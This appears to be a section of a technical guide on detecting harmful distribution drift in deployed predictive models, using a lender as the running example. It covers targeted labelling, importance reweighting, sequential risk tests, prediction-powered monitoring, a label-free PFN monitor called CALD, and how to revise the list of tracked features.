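For faults that recur, a team can also record how each one affects the model. Siirtola and Röning (2023), in *Feature Relevance Analysis to Explain Concept Drift*, did this for a model that recognises physical activities from phone sensors and learns from its own predicted labels. They trained one model on nearly clean labels and one for each of three known labelling faults, then compared the importance of 20 features across the models. When biking was labelled as walking, the summed change in importance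 for three features had a different sign than under the other two faults. They chose such patterns for telling the faults apart by hand and tested them on the same ten people whose data they had used to choose them, so the evidence is preliminary.

### Labelling the part that changed

Knowing which columns drifted helps a team decide which cases to label. Suppose the drift affects 30% of a lender's cases and accuracy in that group falls from 80% to 60%, which lowers overall accuracy from 80% to 74%. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 290 labeled cases chosen at random for an 80% chance of detecting the fall, but only about 30 if all come from the affected group.

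If no single column defines the group, the team can start with the rows that a domain classifier most confidently labels as new, as Rabanser and colleagues suggest. These are the most extreme cases, so the drop in accuracy on them probably overstates the damage. In either case, the team has to multiply the group's share by the loss in the group to get the overall loss, which is 0.3 × 20 = 6 percentage points in this example.

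### Estimating performance without labels

When no new labels are available, a team can reweight the old ones. It multiplies the loss on each labelled reference row by q(x)/p(x), the ratio of the row's current probability to its reference probability, and averages the results. Suppose a model is right for 90% of direct applicants and 70% of broker applicants, and the broker applicants' share rises from 20% to 50%. Direct applicants get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and broker applicants get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimated accuracy falls from 86% to 80%.

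This estimate is correct only if the model is right as often as before within each group, which holds under covariate drift but can fail under concept drift. The reference data must also contain every kind of case that occurs now. If the lender had no brokers before, it has no old broker cases to reweight. Groups that were rare before cause a milder version of this problem, because their few old cases get large weights and dominate the estimate.

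Another option is to average the model's stated confidence. This works only if the probabilities are still calibrated on the current data, meaning about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are right. The team can't check this without labels, which it doesn't have.

### Testing whether the risk has risen

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should ignore benign shifts and raise an alarm only when performance has fallen by more than a chosen tolerance ε. They measure performance by the risk, the model's average loss, such as its error rate. The null hypothesis is that the current risk is at most the reference risk plus ε.

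Their procedure needs labels for at least some current cases, though the labels can arrive late:

1. From labelled reference rows, calculate an upper confidence bound U on the reference risk.
2. After each new label, calculate a lower confidence bound L on the average risk since monitoring began. Use a type of bound that stays valid however often one checks it.
3. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U + ε.

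If each of the two bounds has a 2.5% chance of error, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee holds for any kind of drift, but it requires independent rows and losses with a fixed maximum.

The margins can be large. The simplest bound puts U 4.3 percentage points above the measured error rate with 1,000 reference rows, and 1.4 points above it with 10,000. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend tighter bounds for losses that vary little.

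Averaging since launch also delays some alarms. Suppose the error rate is 10% for the first 1,000 cases and 20% afterwards, with a tolerance of 5 points. The average doesn't pass 15% until another 1,000 cases have arrived, and the confidence margins delay the alarm further. One remedy in the paper starts a new test at every time point and raises an alarm when any test does. This limits how often false alarms occur, but no longer limits the chance of ever having one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, the expected delay is shorter when the increase in risk is larger.

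Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels needed by letting a second model label the remaining cases. The estimated risk is

η · (loss on unlabelled cases, using the second model's labels) + (loss on labelled cases, using true labels) − η · (loss on labelled cases, using the second model's labels)

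The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the second model. Suppose η is 1 and the second model's labels imply an error rate of 12% on 10,000 unlabelled cases and 11% on 100 labelled ones. If the true error rate on those 100 is 15%, the estimate is 12 + 15 − 11 = 16%. The last two terms correct the second model's bias, so the estimate is right on average however bad that model is, although a bad model makes it noisier.

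Zhang and colleagues use this estimate in the procedure of Podkopaev and Ramdas and keep its false-alarm guarantee. They report earlier and more accurate detection on image classification, language model and telecommunications tasks. The labelled cases must be a random sample of the current ones, or the team must reweight them if it used a targeted sample. When the loss is a simple count of errors, the deployed model can't also serve as the second labeller, because its labels would always match its own predictions.

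A 2024 monitor by Amoukou and others uses no labels. It relies on assumptions about the deployed model's calibration that are hard to check, and it typically needs many cases.

### How well a label-free monitor separates harm from novelty

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) test a label-free monitor on this distinction in *When to Trust a PFN*. A prior-fitted network (PFN) is a model trained on millions of artificial tables. It takes a new training table as input and makes predictions for new rows without further training.

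The monitor, called CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the network to predict correctly on a small labelled reference set and to contradict its own predictions on the new batch. If the new batch resembles the reference data, these goals conflict, and the loss on the labelled set stays high. If the batch is different, the network can meet both goals, and the loss falls. CALD raises an alarm when the loss is lower than in 95% of earlier trials on normal batches.

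The study used 14 datasets, half of them ordinary tables and half images or text converted to numbers. A shift counted as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, as it did on seven of the datasets. The table gives averages of the published results for CALD on two PFNs, TabPFN and TabICL, and for three of the 15 other monitors.

| Monitor | Harmful shifts flagged | Benign shifts flagged |
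|---|---|---|
| CALD on TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD on TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Confidence in the predicted class | 95% | 55% |
| GradOrth, which uses the network's gradients | 76% | 36% |
| MMD | 94% | 83% |

MMD detected most harmful shifts largely because it flagged nearly everything. CALD on TabICL had the best balance in the table, but it was only slightly better than the model's plain confidence, and CALD on TabPFN did worse than confidence on harmful shifts. Nguyen and colleagues often quote the better of the two CALD versions for each dataset, but a team couldn't know in advance which version that would be. They also used known shifted data to choose a learning rate for each dataset, though they report similar average detection with a fixed rate.

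Some of the false alarms are debatable. Accuracy on the Bank dataset fell by 4.4 points, just under the limit, and both versions of CALD flagged it at least 98% of the time. Many teams would want that alarm. That reasoning doesn't apply to a dataset on diabetes readmissions, where accuracy rose by 2.3 points and both versions still raised an alarm in at least 92% of trials.

The paper also explains that such errors are unavoidable because the change in accuracy depends only on how much probability moves into or out of the region where the model is wrong. A monitor without labels can't locate that region, so it also responds to movement elsewhere. CALD doesn't cover label drift or concept drift. A label-free alarm therefore justifies collecting some labels, but it is only a weak reason to retrain the model.

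### Revising the tracked list

None of these studies tests a procedure for revising the list of tracked features, so the one described here is a synthesis. After each alarm, the lender records which columns the diagnosis identified as the source, how much the predictions changed, and what the labels showed once they arrived.

A column that has caused harmful drift more than once should get its own test, even if it ranked too low for the initial list. The lender should add the columns where the drift started, which may not include the one whose histogram moved most. In the payments example, the lender would add card and car payments instead of the total. If the harm came from a change in the relationship between columns, the lender should add those columns to the joint test or track a ratio such as debt to income.

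If a column keeps raising harmless alarms and a better-matched reference window wouldn't stop them, that is a reason to test it less often. A few harmless alarms are weak evidence, though. If a column's first three alarms were all harmless, the 95% upper limit on its true share of harmful alarms is still 63%. The limit falls to 26% after ten alarms, all harmless, and to about 10% after thirty. Testing the column monthly instead of weekly is safer than dropping it, and its validity checks should continue as before.

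The untracked columns also need a periodic check, because a column without a test can't raise a useful alarm. Once a quarter, the lender can run a domain classifier or DataFix on the full table, setting aside a small share of the false-alarm allowance for this check. This requires keeping a sample of complete rows, including the untracked columns.

The lender should also investigate any fall in accuracy that didn't trigger an alarm. If a column outside the list had drifted, the lender can consider adding it. If the outcomes point to concept drift instead, the lender needs faster labels, or a new column that records what changed.
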